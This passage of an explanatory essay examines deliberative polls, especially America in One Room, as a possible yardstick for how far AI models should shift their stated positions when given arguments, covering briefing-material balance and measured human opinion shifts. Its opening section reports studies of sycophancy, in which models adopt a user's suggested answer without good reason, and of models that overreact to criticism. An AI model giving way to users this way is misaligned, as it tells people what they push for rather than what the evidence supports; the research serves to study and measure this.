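# Deliberative polls as a standard for how far AI models should change their positions

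## What deliberative polls are and why they have been proposed as a yardstick for AI

A deliberative poll is an opinion survey that a random sample of people take twice, with a period of study and discussion in between. The participants read balanced material on the issues, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988 to find out what the public would think about a question if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Researchers have recently begun to use the results to evaluate large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

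People constantly argue with AI models, and the models' answers often change as a result. A model that changes its answer whenever someone objects is unreliable, because the answer depends on how hard the last person pushed, but one that never changes its answer ignores good reasons along with bad ones. Deliberative polls are of interest because anyone testing whether a model moves too much or too little needs some idea of how much movement would be right.

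Much of the research has concerned models that give way too easily. This is usually called sycophancy, which here means giving a user's view more weight than the support offered for it warrants. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) treat it as a faulty form of in-context updating, the otherwise useful process by which a model revises its answer because of information in the text it is given. They asked models factual questions, added a claim that a different answer was correct, and varied who made the claim. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 98% and 27%. In half of these cases the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was right. A good part of Opus 5's resistance to users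 was therefore resistance to new information in general.

Training against sycophancy can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often small open models dropped a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one without giving a reason, and how often the models corrected a wrong answer after receiving a reference note. The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B afterwards dropped right answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones from the note 53.7 points less often. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls this opposite failure stubbornness: a model keeps its original answer although the supplied text supports another. Both failures can occur in the same model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices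 and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview held too strongly to their first answers, yet overreacted to advice that contradicted them.

A tester can check a model's answers to factual questions against an answer key, but no key exists for questions such as whether the United States should raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour. Deliberative polls look attractive for such questions because they record how far ordinary people moved on similar ones after hearing both sides.

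### The poll, stage by stage

In a deliberative poll, organisers draw a random sample of the population and ask its members for their opinions. They then send the participants vetted briefing materials that set out proposals with arguments for and against each. The participants meet, traditionally for a weekend, discuss the proposals in small groups under trained moderators, and agree on questions to put to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original questions again.

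Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describe a version in which participants answer questionnaires at recruitment, on arrival and at the close. The change from the first to the last covers the whole process, including whatever people read and discussed at home once they knew they were going. The change from the second to the last covers only the weekend. A researcher who uses the shift from a deliberative poll has to know which of these two changes was measured.

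America in One Room, a poll of American registered voters held in Dallas in 2019, shows how the sampling works. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) reports that the survey organisation NORC randomly divided a representative sample into a group that might attend and a control group. In the first group, 2,741 people completed the opening questionnaire, and the organisers assembled 526 delegates from those willing to take part. The 1,101 respondents in the control group stayed at home, and 844 of them completed the second survey.

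The control group, or control condition, answers the same questions without the relevant arguments, so that researchers can subtract changes that would have happened anyway. What the control group receives varies between polls. According to Participedia, both groups in the 2019 poll received the briefing materials. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two later online polls in which the control group received only the two surveys. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effect of the reading in the later polls, but largely excludes it in the 2019 poll.

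In early American press coverage, Time's *Public Opinion* suggested that Fishkin, then at the University of Texas, might have invented something better than the campaign poll. The televised National Issues Convention followed in 1996 with 466 participants, and Fishkin's centre moved to Stanford in 2003. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run the method more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Much of the recent work happens online. Goyal and colleagues describe rooms of typically 5 to 12 people, where software moderates by keeping a queue of speakers and giving each of them up to 45 seconds.

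AI has become a regular subject of deliberative polls. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which the lab convened 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. A month later, 503 people in India and the United States deliberated on how AI agents should be used. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, that forum also involved Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and other firms. Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, announced a wider forum with more companies for 2026. In these events people give their views about AI, which is different from using a poll to evaluate an AI model.

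The Stanford lab holds that the changes in a deliberative poll represent the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become more informed and engaged. That is an inference from a few hundred participants to a public that never deliberated. Using the shift as a standard for a model's answers also assumes that a model given the same arguments should move about as far as the people did.

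### Positions, arguments and shifts

Comparing a model with people requires some way of saying what the model's view is. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text given all the text before it, and the system normally picks among the candidates at random in line with those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs, and any change in the preceding text can change the odds. A model's position, in the sense used here, is the answer it gives to a contested question, on a scale or as a choice. Behind any single answer lies a distribution, so researchers usually ask many times. On a scale from 0 to 10, where p(k) is the share of runs that produce the answer k, a natural summary is the average:

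average position = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 10·p(10)

The model's shift is this average with the argument in the text minus the average without it.

When the answers are only yes or no, some researchers report the most common one. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, collected 50 responses to each question and labelled the result by its majority. This is simple, but it can hide how much a model's answers changed. If a model answers yes in 48 of 50 runs, and in 27 after reading an argument, it has moved 42 percentage points but keeps its label. Afall from 26 to 24 is only 4 points but counts as changing sides. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, a test built on 107 contentious American issues, recorded the share of runs on each side as well as the most common answer. With no arguments supplied, 222 of the 575 combinations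 of model and issue had at least 95% of runs on one side. Others were close to even, and Claude Opus 4 split evenly on whether Ronald Reagan was an effective president.

A model's preferences also depend on the surrounding task, even when that task contains no argument. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, sometimes in response to a bare question and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Changing the task altered the models' preferences far more than rewording the question did. The rates at which the models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A before-and-after test of a model therefore has to keep everything except the argument fixed, or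 researchers will mistake the effect of a different task for persuasion.

None of this requires deciding whether models believe anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that describing highly capable models as having beliefs predicts their behaviour well, but it leaves open the philosophical question of whether "belief" is strictly the correct word. Using the word "position" leaves that question open too.

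A one-sided argument is material that supports only one answer to the question, such as the lists of three to seven plain sentences that Cisneros-Velarde used. A balanced argument presents both sides, but researchers define balance differently. Triedman and Shmatikov's balanced condition contained an equal number of randomly chosen arguments for each side, and a separate condition favoured one side three to one. The organisers of America in One Room relied on vetting by policy experts from both parties. Equal numbers do not guarantee equal strength, and if three strong arguments face three weak ones, it is reasonable for a reader to move toward the strong side.

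There are also two ways to measure how far a group has moved, and they can disagree completely. Net shift is the change in the group's average position. Gross change is the average size of the individual moves, whatever their direction:

net shift = average of (after − before)

gross change = average of |after − before|

Suppose ten people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Five move from 4 to 6, and the other five move from 6 to 4. The gross change is 2 and the net shift is zero. Everyone has changed sides, but the spread of opinion is the same as before, with five people at 4 and five at 6, so anyone who saw only the totals before and after would conclude that nothing had happened.

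This hidden movement is common in real polls. Goyal and colleagues ranked participants by their score on each question and compared the rankings before and after deliberation. In the two online polls with control groups, deliberation changed the rankings more than retaking the survey did on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other.

Gross change also has a weakness, because it picks up noise. People tick 6 one week and 7 the next for no particular reason, and averaging the absolute differences counts this as movement. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found that AI agents playing Korean citizens also changed 16% of their answers when simply given the survey again.

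The choice between the two measures matters for a standard about models. In the example above, a model held to the net shift should stay where it is, while one held to the gross change should move two points, in a direction the measure doesn't specify. Net shift is the more natural candidate because it has a direction, but a small net shift is poor evidence that the arguments didn't change people's views.

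### Three uses in evaluating AI

Researchers have set deliberative polls beside AI models for different purposes, and a good result for one purpose can be irrelevant to another.

One proposed use of deliberative polls is to judge how AI changes people's views. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the opinions of 4,088 Americans before and after conversations with chatbots and compared the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. Deliberative polls are appealing as a standard because people who disagree about which way opinion should move may still agree that balanced discussion is a fair way to change it. This design measures changes in users' opinions, so a chatbot could shift its users just as a deliberative poll would without ever changing its own answers. Hewitt and colleagues also caution against training models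 to match the benchmark.

Deliberative polls have also been used to judge how well AI models imitate people. Some survey researchers would like to replace costly human samples with personas, which are descriptions of people that a model is told to answer as. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built personas from the records of America in One Room participants, gave them balanced briefings and compared their shifts with the real ones. They chose deliberative polling partly because people and models can read the same briefing, though the human participants also had discussions and access to experts. Later sections use their categories of overshoot, where the model moves the same way as people but much further; reversal, where it moves the opposite way; and rigidity, where it hardly moves. Jang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a 2017 South Korean poll on two nuclear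 reactors.

Deliberative polls are only one possible source of human data for testing how well models imitate people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. Models playing the original posters agreed with the posters' real verdicts only slightly better than chance. The forum data show whether a single reply changed one person's mind, but they don't measure a group's average shift after hearing both sides, as a deliberative poll does.

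The remaining purpose is to judge how far a model's position should move when it answers as itself, without a persona. Several researchers have measured such movement. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models barely moved on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but moved readily on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation. Triedman and Shmatikov come closest to what a deliberative standard would need, using both one-sided and balanced arguments, neutral questions and repeated trials. But they decline to say how open-minded a model should be, and they have no human shifts for comparison. No published study appears to have compared a model's own shift with the shift in a deliberative poll on the same questions and treated the human shift as the right amount.

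Such a study would be easy enough to run, but its result could be hard to interpret. Suppose the participants in a poll moved from 6.0 to 5.0 on a proposal, and a model that received the same briefing moved from 6.5 to 4.5. The magnitude ratio, which is the model's shift divided by the human shift, is 2. In a test of personas, that is a failure by definition, because the model was supposed to behave like the participants. If the model was answering as itself, it may have been too easily swayed, or the people may have been too slow to move, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

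## How balanced briefing materials are made

Comparing a model's shift in position with a person's makes sense only if both were responding to much the same arguments. Participants in a deliberative poll get many of their arguments from the briefing materials, so anyone who wants to reuse those materials on a model needs to know who chose the arguments and how.

### From the issue to the booklet

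The organisers first decide what people will discuss. For America in One Room in 2019, they took five broad issues largely from an earlier NORC survey that had asked what the public hoped to hear about in the presidential campaign. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, write that presidential candidates of both parties, or other policymakers, were discussing the poll's 47 proposals at the time. For a 2023 poll on electoral reform, the organisers relied more on specialists. According to Democracy Journal, whose reporter sat in on one of the discussion groups, Fishkin and his colleagues had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the list of about forty reforms.

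The next step is to draft the materials. In 2023, scholars at Stanford wrote the background text, and Norman Bradburn, a former director of NORC, used their descriptions to write the survey. In 2019, the writers tried to state concisely the strongest evidence-based arguments on each side of every proposal. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, has said that they deliberately kept the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama" out of the materials.

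An advisory committee whose members hold different views then checks the draft for balance and accuracy. The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Climate and Energy* (2021), the briefing book for a 2021 poll on climate policy, lists about 35 advisers, including people from Shell, the oilfield company Baker Hughes, the Environmental Defense Fund and WE ACT for Environmental Justice. Oil company advisers and environmental campaigners each have good reason to object if the draft makes a weak case for their side of the debate over natural gas.

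About half of those advisers also agreed to sit on the panels that answered participants' questions. The same overlap occurred in a forum on AI chatbots that Stanford held with Meta, where the committee that vetted the briefing on 38 proposals also supplied many of the experts (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). A participant who doubted something in the briefing might therefore ask one of the people who had approved it.

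The 2021 book runs to about sixty pages, but Fishkin's covering letter advised people to start with the videos and summaries and not to worry if they had no time for the whole document. In 2023 the Democracy Journal reporter couldn't tell how many of the group had read any of the material. Stanford has since posted the 2021 book and four short videos on its page for the event, so other researchers can inspect and reuse them.

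Fishkin and colleagues write that the control group in the 2019 poll did not receive the booklet. Participedia says it did, but Fishkin and colleagues ran the poll and are the better authority. If they are right, the difference between the two groups includes any effect of reading the booklet. California 100's *California Considers* (2023) describes a poll whose organisers used two control groups and showed the video briefing to one of them. This design could help separate the effect of the briefing from that of the deliberation.

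### One proposal on the page

One proposal in the 2021 book is that the United States should "encourage building new generation nuclear plants that minimize waste and safety risks". It appears in a three-column table beside the arguments for it and the arguments against it.

There are four arguments in favour of nuclear power. Newer reactors are much safer, and the next generation will be safer still and produce less waste. Reaching net zero (removing as much greenhouse gas as the country emits) in time would be very difficult without nuclear power. China builds nuclear plants far more cheaply, and modular construction and updated regulations could lower American costs. Nuclear power is also available on demand, so it complements wind and solar well.

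There are also four arguments against nuclear power. Accidents could still be catastrophic. The country has no policy for the permanent disposal of nuclear waste. The plants are tempting targets for terrorists. And until the government updates its regulations, nuclear power will cost more than other zero-emission electricity and take longer to build than it does abroad.

The case in favour takes up about 125 words and the case against about 90, though the table looks even. Three of the four arguments against also include a concession: that accidents may do less harm than before, that newer reactors produce less waste, and that safety has improved. The arguments in favour contain hardly any. The proposal itself refers to plants that "minimize waste and safety risks", so it partly answers two of the objections before the reader reaches them.

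None of this has to be deliberate. A supporter of nuclear power could reply that the new reactors really are safer and that a fair opponent should admit it. The same book also has a later table on using nuclear power alongside renewables. It includes a blunter objection, that nuclear plants take too long to build even on optimistic assumptions. A researcher who copied only the first table would leave that objection out.

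### What "balanced" can mean

The easiest rule to check is that each side has the same number of arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov applied this rule in their tests of models, but Stanford's organisers don't follow it strictly. The table on rooftop solar power, for instance, has one argument for and two against. Equal length is also easy to check. The nuclear table has the same number of arguments on each side, but one side is longer.

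Giving both sides equal persuasive strength would fix the result in advance, though it sounds fairer than either alternative. Suppose the organisers tested the arguments on volunteers and adjusted the booklet until both sides were equally persuasive. The average volunteer would end up where he or she began, because the booklet was designed to produce no net shift. The shift can reflect the merits of a proposal only if the organisers let the better case be more persuasive. Their stated aim in 2019, to present the strongest evidence-based arguments for each side, allows this, because the best case for a bad proposal may still be weak.

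Briefing materials can also give each side space in proportion to the evidence for it. Whether that is sensible depends on the kind of question. On the factual question of whether human activity is warming the planet, a table with four equally long arguments on each side would suggest that the matter is unsettled. The 2021 book instead states in its introduction that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is raising temperatures, and it uses the tables for the question of what to do about it. That seems right, but the principle can't be applied exactly, because agreement among 97% of scientists doesn't translate into 97% of the words, and the share of experts who agree is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence.

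Another proposal in the book is that a climate plan should require wealthier nations to use less energy over time, while poorer ones use more in order to develop. An argument in favour is that advanced industrial nations use about ten times as much energy per person as Kenya and should let poorer countries catch up. An argument against is that Americans became rich through hard work, and that it would be unfair to ask them to give up what they consume. This is a question of value, and two people can disagree about it even if they agree on every figure about energy use. Evidence can't determine how much space each side should get, so equal space is a reasonable default.

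Most proposals mix questions of fact, such as how often a modern reactor fails, with questions of value, such as how much risk a town should accept for cleaner electricity. Giving both sides equal space can mislead readers about the failure rate and still be fair on the acceptable risk. The writers therefore have to sort the material almost sentence by sentence, and they won't always succeed. In the table on reaching net zero by 2050, one argument against the goal is that people have predicted disaster every decade, "yet we are still here". This reintroduces some doubt about science that the introduction had treated as settled.

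### The objection that experts shape the result

Critics object that choosing which arguments go into the briefing materials gives the organisers and their advisers influence over the outcome. A writer for openDemocracy asked whether participants in Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 poll, had enough information and whether their discussions were as impartial as the organisers claimed. A largely sympathetic reporter for Democracy Journal remarked that political scientists are hardly the final authority on how to save democracy, and thought conservatives had good reason to fear that calm deliberation favours the kind of reforms mainstream figures propose.

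The choice of proposals may matter more than the balance of arguments under each. The 2021 book uses net zero as its reference point, on the grounds that most nations and much of the private sector had already adopted it, so many of its proposals are about how to get there. One is that any price on carbon emissions should start small and then rise. Both arguments against it are that the price should start high, which would be stronger action. The case for having no carbon price is in another table.

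Defenders reply that the organisers guard against bias by consulting people who disagree. In Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, Diamond stresses that everyone should have the same balanced, objective information, with both sides presented fairly. When members of a webinar audience asked about bias in the 2021 poll, Stanford cited the vetting, the oil and gas representatives among the speakers and, above all, the participants' own ratings. Of the participants, 83% said the briefing materials were valuable in helping them clarify their positions (88% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 80% of Republicans).

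Those figures are good evidence that people of all parties found the booklet useful, but weaker evidence that it was fair, because a slanted booklet can also help people make up their minds. Stanford added that it had asked participants directly whether the papers were balanced, but gave no figure in its reply. On a closer measure of balance, 70% agreed that the discussion software tried to make sure opposing arguments were considered (66% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats).

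A booklet could get a perfect fairness score and still omit arguments, because readers rarely notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. In a real poll, the discussions offer some protection, since participants and experts can raise points that the booklet leaves out.

### When a model gets only the document

A model that reads only the booklet loses that protection. In the 2023 discussion of ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, one participant dismissed the idea because she might dislike the candidate she ranked last. Another, who had clearly read the materials, explained that she could vote for just one. Later the group agreed on questions for experts. The booklet contains no such exchanges, though a researcher could give the model a transcript of them. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which information alone changed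 few minds. However, the model does receive every word of the booklet, which many participants may only have skimmed.

The order of the arguments also needs attention. People can look back and forth between two columns, whereas a model receives a single sequence of text in which one side has to come first. Software that extracts text from the PDF of the 2021 book can make matters worse by running several proposals together ahead of their arguments, so that it is unclear which argument belongs to which proposal. A researcher can restore the table by hand and then test both orders:

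order effect = average position with "for" first − average position with "against" first

Suppose a model's position on the nuclear proposal is 6.0 without any arguments, 6.4 when the case in favour comes first and 5.6 when the case against comes first. The order effect is 0.8. The average over both orders is 6.0, so the arguments have produced no net change, but a researcher who used only the printed order, with the case in favour first, would report a shift of 0.4 towards nuclear power.

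Facts also go out of date. One argument against solar power in the 2021 book mentions import tariffs "set to expire in February 2022", and the book describes the November 2021 climate conference in Glasgow as a future event. UH Hobby School's *Policy Options*, a briefing document for a University of Houston poll on immigration, mixes current law with ideas for the future, and a change in the law could turn one into the other. A model trained on later data may discount an outdated argument for a reason that no participant had. The researcher can tell the model to answer as of the date of the poll. The researcher can also update the facts, but then the model and the participants will have read different booklets. If the booklet and the poll's results were published, the model may also have seen both during training.

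### Cutting a one-sided version from the same table

To find out how far a model's own position moves when it hears only one side, a researcher needs a one-sided text that matches the balanced one in everything else. Deleting a column from the nuclear table isn't enough. The remaining text has half as many arguments and roughly half the length, so a difference in the model's answers could come from either of those changes. A better method is to fix the total amount of argument and vary only the mix:

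| Version | Arguments for | Arguments against | Length of this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| For only | 4 | 0 | about 100 words |
| Against only | 0 | 4 | about 100 words |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | about 100 words |
| Control | 0 | 0 | about 100 words of neutral text |

The balanced version uses only two of the four arguments on each side, and picking the weakest two from one side would tilt it toward the other. There are six ways to choose two arguments from four, so there are 36 possible balanced versions. Using all 36 avoids this problem because each argument then appears equally often. Comparing the model's shift with the human shift also requires a run with the full table, because the participants were given all eight arguments.

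A single argument can contain several claims. The first argument for nuclear power contains at least four: newer reactors are safer, other countries are already deploying them, the government is funding prototypes of the next generation, and that generation will be even better. The argument about terrorists contains only one. Cutting every argument to a single claim of about 25 words keeps both the length and the number of claims equal.

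The two sides must also match in tone. The case in favour uses phrases such as "much safer" and "greatly reduced", while the first argument against begins by admitting that the consequences of accidents may be lower. That admission supports the other side, so it does not belong in a one-sided text. Neither does the opening of the waste argument, which the researcher could shorten to a statement that the country has no policy for permanent disposal. The balanced version should use the same edited sentence so that the argument is equally strong in both texts.

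The background needs the same treatment. The 2021 book's summary of energy sources mentions both the good safety record that some people claim for nuclear power and the danger of meltdowns, so a "one-sided" version that kept this passage would still contain both sides. But the wording of the proposal has to stay the same, because it is the question that people answered. Any effect the wording has on the answers is also present in the control version, so it cancels out when the researcher subtracts the control result.

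Editing the briefing materials gives the researcher the same power over the content that critics object to organisers having. The same remedy can apply, with a supporter and an opponent of nuclear power each checking that the shortened arguments still make their own side's case.

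## How far opinions move in deliberative polls and what moves them

Comparing a model with the participants in a deliberative poll requires both the briefing materials and a measure of how far the participants' opinions moved. America in One Room is a good place to begin, because its organisers published each party's average answers on 26 proposals before and after the event. A test of personas or of a model's own position would use these human averages as its target.

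### Four days in Dallas

The 526 delegates arrived at a Dallas hotel late in the afternoon of Thursday, September 19, 2019, and left after lunch on Sunday. NORC had recruited them and the control group from a standing, nationally representative survey panel. According to Fishkin and colleagues, 523 of the 526 delegates stayed to the end and completed the final questionnaire.

The organisers assigned each delegate at random to a group of about 13 people, which stayed together all weekend. Discussions and expert panels alternated in 90-minute sessions, and the groups could send questions to neutral fact checkers. Nobody called for a show of hands, and the delegates gave their final answers in a confidential questionnaire, so they had less reason to go along with the group.

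They rated each of the 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 that divided the parties most sharply before the event. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats stood at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. The average answers on seven of the 26 show how much the results varied:

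| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 |
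| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 → 3.27 | 5.66 → 5.42 |

Across all 26 proposals, the Democrats' average moved by a mean of 0.67 points and the Republicans' by 1.06, ignoring direction. The largest change was on the savings bond, where the Democrats' average fell by 3.31 points, partly because they worried about the cost of such programmes and the national debt. Neither party moved by as much as a quarter of a point on either of the two taxes. Democrats moved by less than 0.2 points on 11 of the 26 proposals.

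Changes in the percentage of supporters can look much larger than changes in the average answer. Before the event, 79% of Republicans wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to come back legally. Afterwards, 40% did. But the Republicans' average answer fell from 7.9 to 5.3, about a quarter of the scale. Someone who moves from 6 to 4 no longer counts as a supporter, even though their answer has changed by only two points. Comparing the change in a model's average answer with the change in human percentages would therefore make the model look far more rigid than it is.

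The averages can also hide a lot of movement. On capital gains, the Democrats who had started at 10 ended at 7.77 on average, and the Republicans who had started at 0 ended at 2.35. Neither party's average moved noticeably, because other members of each party had moved the opposite way. Some movement away from the extremes is unavoidable, because a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, and even random answers on the second questionnaire would pull the extremes inward. Fishkin and colleagues therefore compared these people with members of the control group who had started at the same extremes. The participants still converged significantly more than the control group on all 26 proposals.

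### Subtracting the control group

This kind of comparison is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Fishkin and colleagues give scores before and after the event, for both participants and a control group, on how warmly Democrats felt about Republicans. Higher scores mean warmer feelings. Among Democrats who attended, the score rose 13.07 points, from 19.49 to 32.56. Among those in the control group, it fell 0.69 points, from 21.75 to 21.06. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76. It is slightly larger than the participants' own change because feelings in the control group had, if anything, cooled.

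The controls barely changed their minds about the policy proposals either, so subtracting their changes makes little difference to the averages. Relative to the control group, Democrats and Republicans ended up significantly closer together, or on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals. They converged significantly on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply.

The subtraction works only if, without the event, the participants would have changed as the controls did. But the participants had chosen to attend, and people willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusually ready to reconsider their views. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up the same poll in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* They report that, before the event, participants and controls gave almost identical answers when asked whether people who strongly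 disagreed with them had good reasons and were thinking clearly. This makes an obvious difference in open-mindedness less likely, though the question may not measure people's willingness to change their own views.

A control group matters even more for gross change. In the 2022 online poll that Goyal and colleagues analysed, the rank correlation between participants' answers before and after deliberation was 0.248 on the median question, against 0.296 in the control group. This correlation is the share of pairs of people who keep the same order minus the share who swap, so about 38% of pairs swapped after deliberation, compared with 35% in the control group, which only took the survey twice. Deliberation therefore accounts for only a small part of the reshuffling. A standard for models based on participants' raw gross change would mostly reflect the unreliability of survey answers.

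### Why some questions move more than others

Other polls used different scales, so their results are hard to compare at a glance. Dividing a shift by the width of its scale and multiplying by ten gives a rough equivalent on the 0 to 10 scale.

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, studied an online poll held in January 2004, during the presidential primaries. It covered nine well-known questions about the Iraq war, trade and the economy, with answers on five-point scales. The largest average shift was 0.30, or 0.75 points out of ten, on whether free trade creates jobs. The smallest was 0.04, or 0.1 out of ten, on sharing control of Iraq with other countries. The mean shift across all nine questions was about 0.4 out of ten, and three of the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. These figures cover the whole sample, before any subtraction,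 so they aren't directly comparable with the party figures from 2019. Yet participants changed their answers to between four and five of the nine questions on average.

In a 2002 deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, participants considered whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the local airport, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new commercial development. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) combined their ratings of the options into scores from −1 to 1. The preference for expanding the airport over closing it to passengers fell by 0.106, or about 0.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over leaving each town in control of its own revenue rose by 0.356, or about 1.8 points on the same 0-to-10 scale.

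Farrar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to salience, meaning how much public attention an issue had already received. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start, correctly answering 39% of factual questions about it, compared with 25% for revenue sharing. People who have already heard the arguments have less to learn from deliberation. Farrar and colleagues add that earlier deliberative polls also tended to produce smaller net shifts on more salient issues.

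The savings bond fits this explanation well, since few people can have had a settled view of it, though it was a centrepiece of one candidate's campaign. Immigration doesn't fit, because it was among the most heavily discussed subjects in American politics in 2019, but the Republicans' average still moved by 1.8 points on a typical immigration proposal. Capital gains taxation gets much less attention, but neither party moved on it.

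How far opinions move may depend more on which arguments people have already heard than on how much they have heard about the issue. The New Haven newspaper's coverage of the airport included the full range of common views. Fishkin and colleagues suspect that partisans, by contrast, form many of their opinions from one side's arguments and have never seriously considered the other's. If so, people can still have a great deal to learn from an opponent about a famous issue. This would explain the different results for immigration and the airport, but nobody measured which arguments the delegates had heard before they came to Dallas.

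There is no single human shift to use as a standard for a model. The right target for the same model might be near zero on the estate tax and two or three points on the savings bond. The difference depends partly on what Americans had read and heard about each by 2019.

### Reading without discussion

The weekend in Dallas combined the booklet, short videos, group discussion, expert panels and conversation over meals, so we can't tell from its results how much each part moved opinions. This is a serious gap for AI research, because most tests of models reproduce only the reading.

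The New Haven poll included an experiment on what moves opinions. Its organisers interviewed 1,032 people from the area and brought 133 of them together for a weekend. Everyone who agreed to come received briefing materials on two issues, the airport and revenue sharing. The organisers then divided the participants into 16 small groups. Eight groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport in Saturday's first session, while the other eight discussed revenue sharing. Everyone filled in the questionnaire again before the groups swapped topics.

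At that point all the participants had received the briefing on both issues and had had time to talk about them at home, but they had formally discussed only one. Farrar and colleagues found these changes since recruitment, on the scale from −1 to 1:

| Change in opinion | Groups that had discussed the issue | Groups that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Towards voluntary or encouraged sharing, over local control | 0.313 | −0.012 |
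| Towards voluntary or encouraged sharing, over compulsory sharing | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| Towards ending airport service, over expanding it | 0.168 | 0.085 |

The clearest result, in the first row, is that people who had discussed revenue sharing moved by the equivalent of 1.6 points out of ten, while people who had only had the briefing and their own conversations did not move. When this second group discussed revenue sharing in the afternoon and again on Sunday, it moved by 0.318, almost exactly as far as the first group had moved in the morning. On the airport, the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance, and most of the modest change seems to have happened before the group discussions began.

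The right-hand column combines the effect of reading with the effect of any conversations people had with family, friends and colleagues after accepting the invitation. Farrar and colleagues suspect that those conversations caused much of the change in opinion on the airport. The figure of −0.012 is also imprecise because the group had 64 people. With a standard error of 0.049, the true effect could be roughly half a point out of ten in either direction.

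An experiment in Tanzania points the same way. After the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, researchers polled a national sample of about 2,000 people and invited 400 of them to two days of videos, group discussions and questions to experts, as described in International Growth Centre's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*. They also tested an information treatment without the deliberation. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, report that deliberation increased support for independent oversight of the gas revenue, limits on government borrowing and selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. The information treatment alone had no significant effects, according to Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*

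The best available estimate of the shift from reading alone is therefore close to zero, though it rests on only two experiments, and both could have missed a small effect. If a model moves two points after reading a balanced briefing, and participants moved two points over the full poll, the two results are less alike than they appear, because the model only read and reading alone seems to have had little effect on people.

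The briefing may have failed to persuade people, or many of them may have barely read it. Between recruitment and the second questionnaire, correct answers to factual questions about revenue sharing rose by only 6 percentage points among the New Haven groups that had not yet discussed it, compared with 40 among those that had. To find out what reading does, researchers would have to check that people had read the material and then survey them before they talked to anyone, which neither experiment did.

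### What the participants hear from each other

If discussion causes most of the change in opinions, then what people say in it matters. Westwood had unusually detailed evidence from the 2004 online poll, in which participants met for five one-hour discussions by voice chat and could not see one another. Transcripts survived for 15 of the 16 groups, covering 264 people. Human coders rated how well speakers justified each relevant statement, from 0 for no justification to 3 for a sophisticated one. They also recorded whether the speaker addressed the whole group or answered a particular person.

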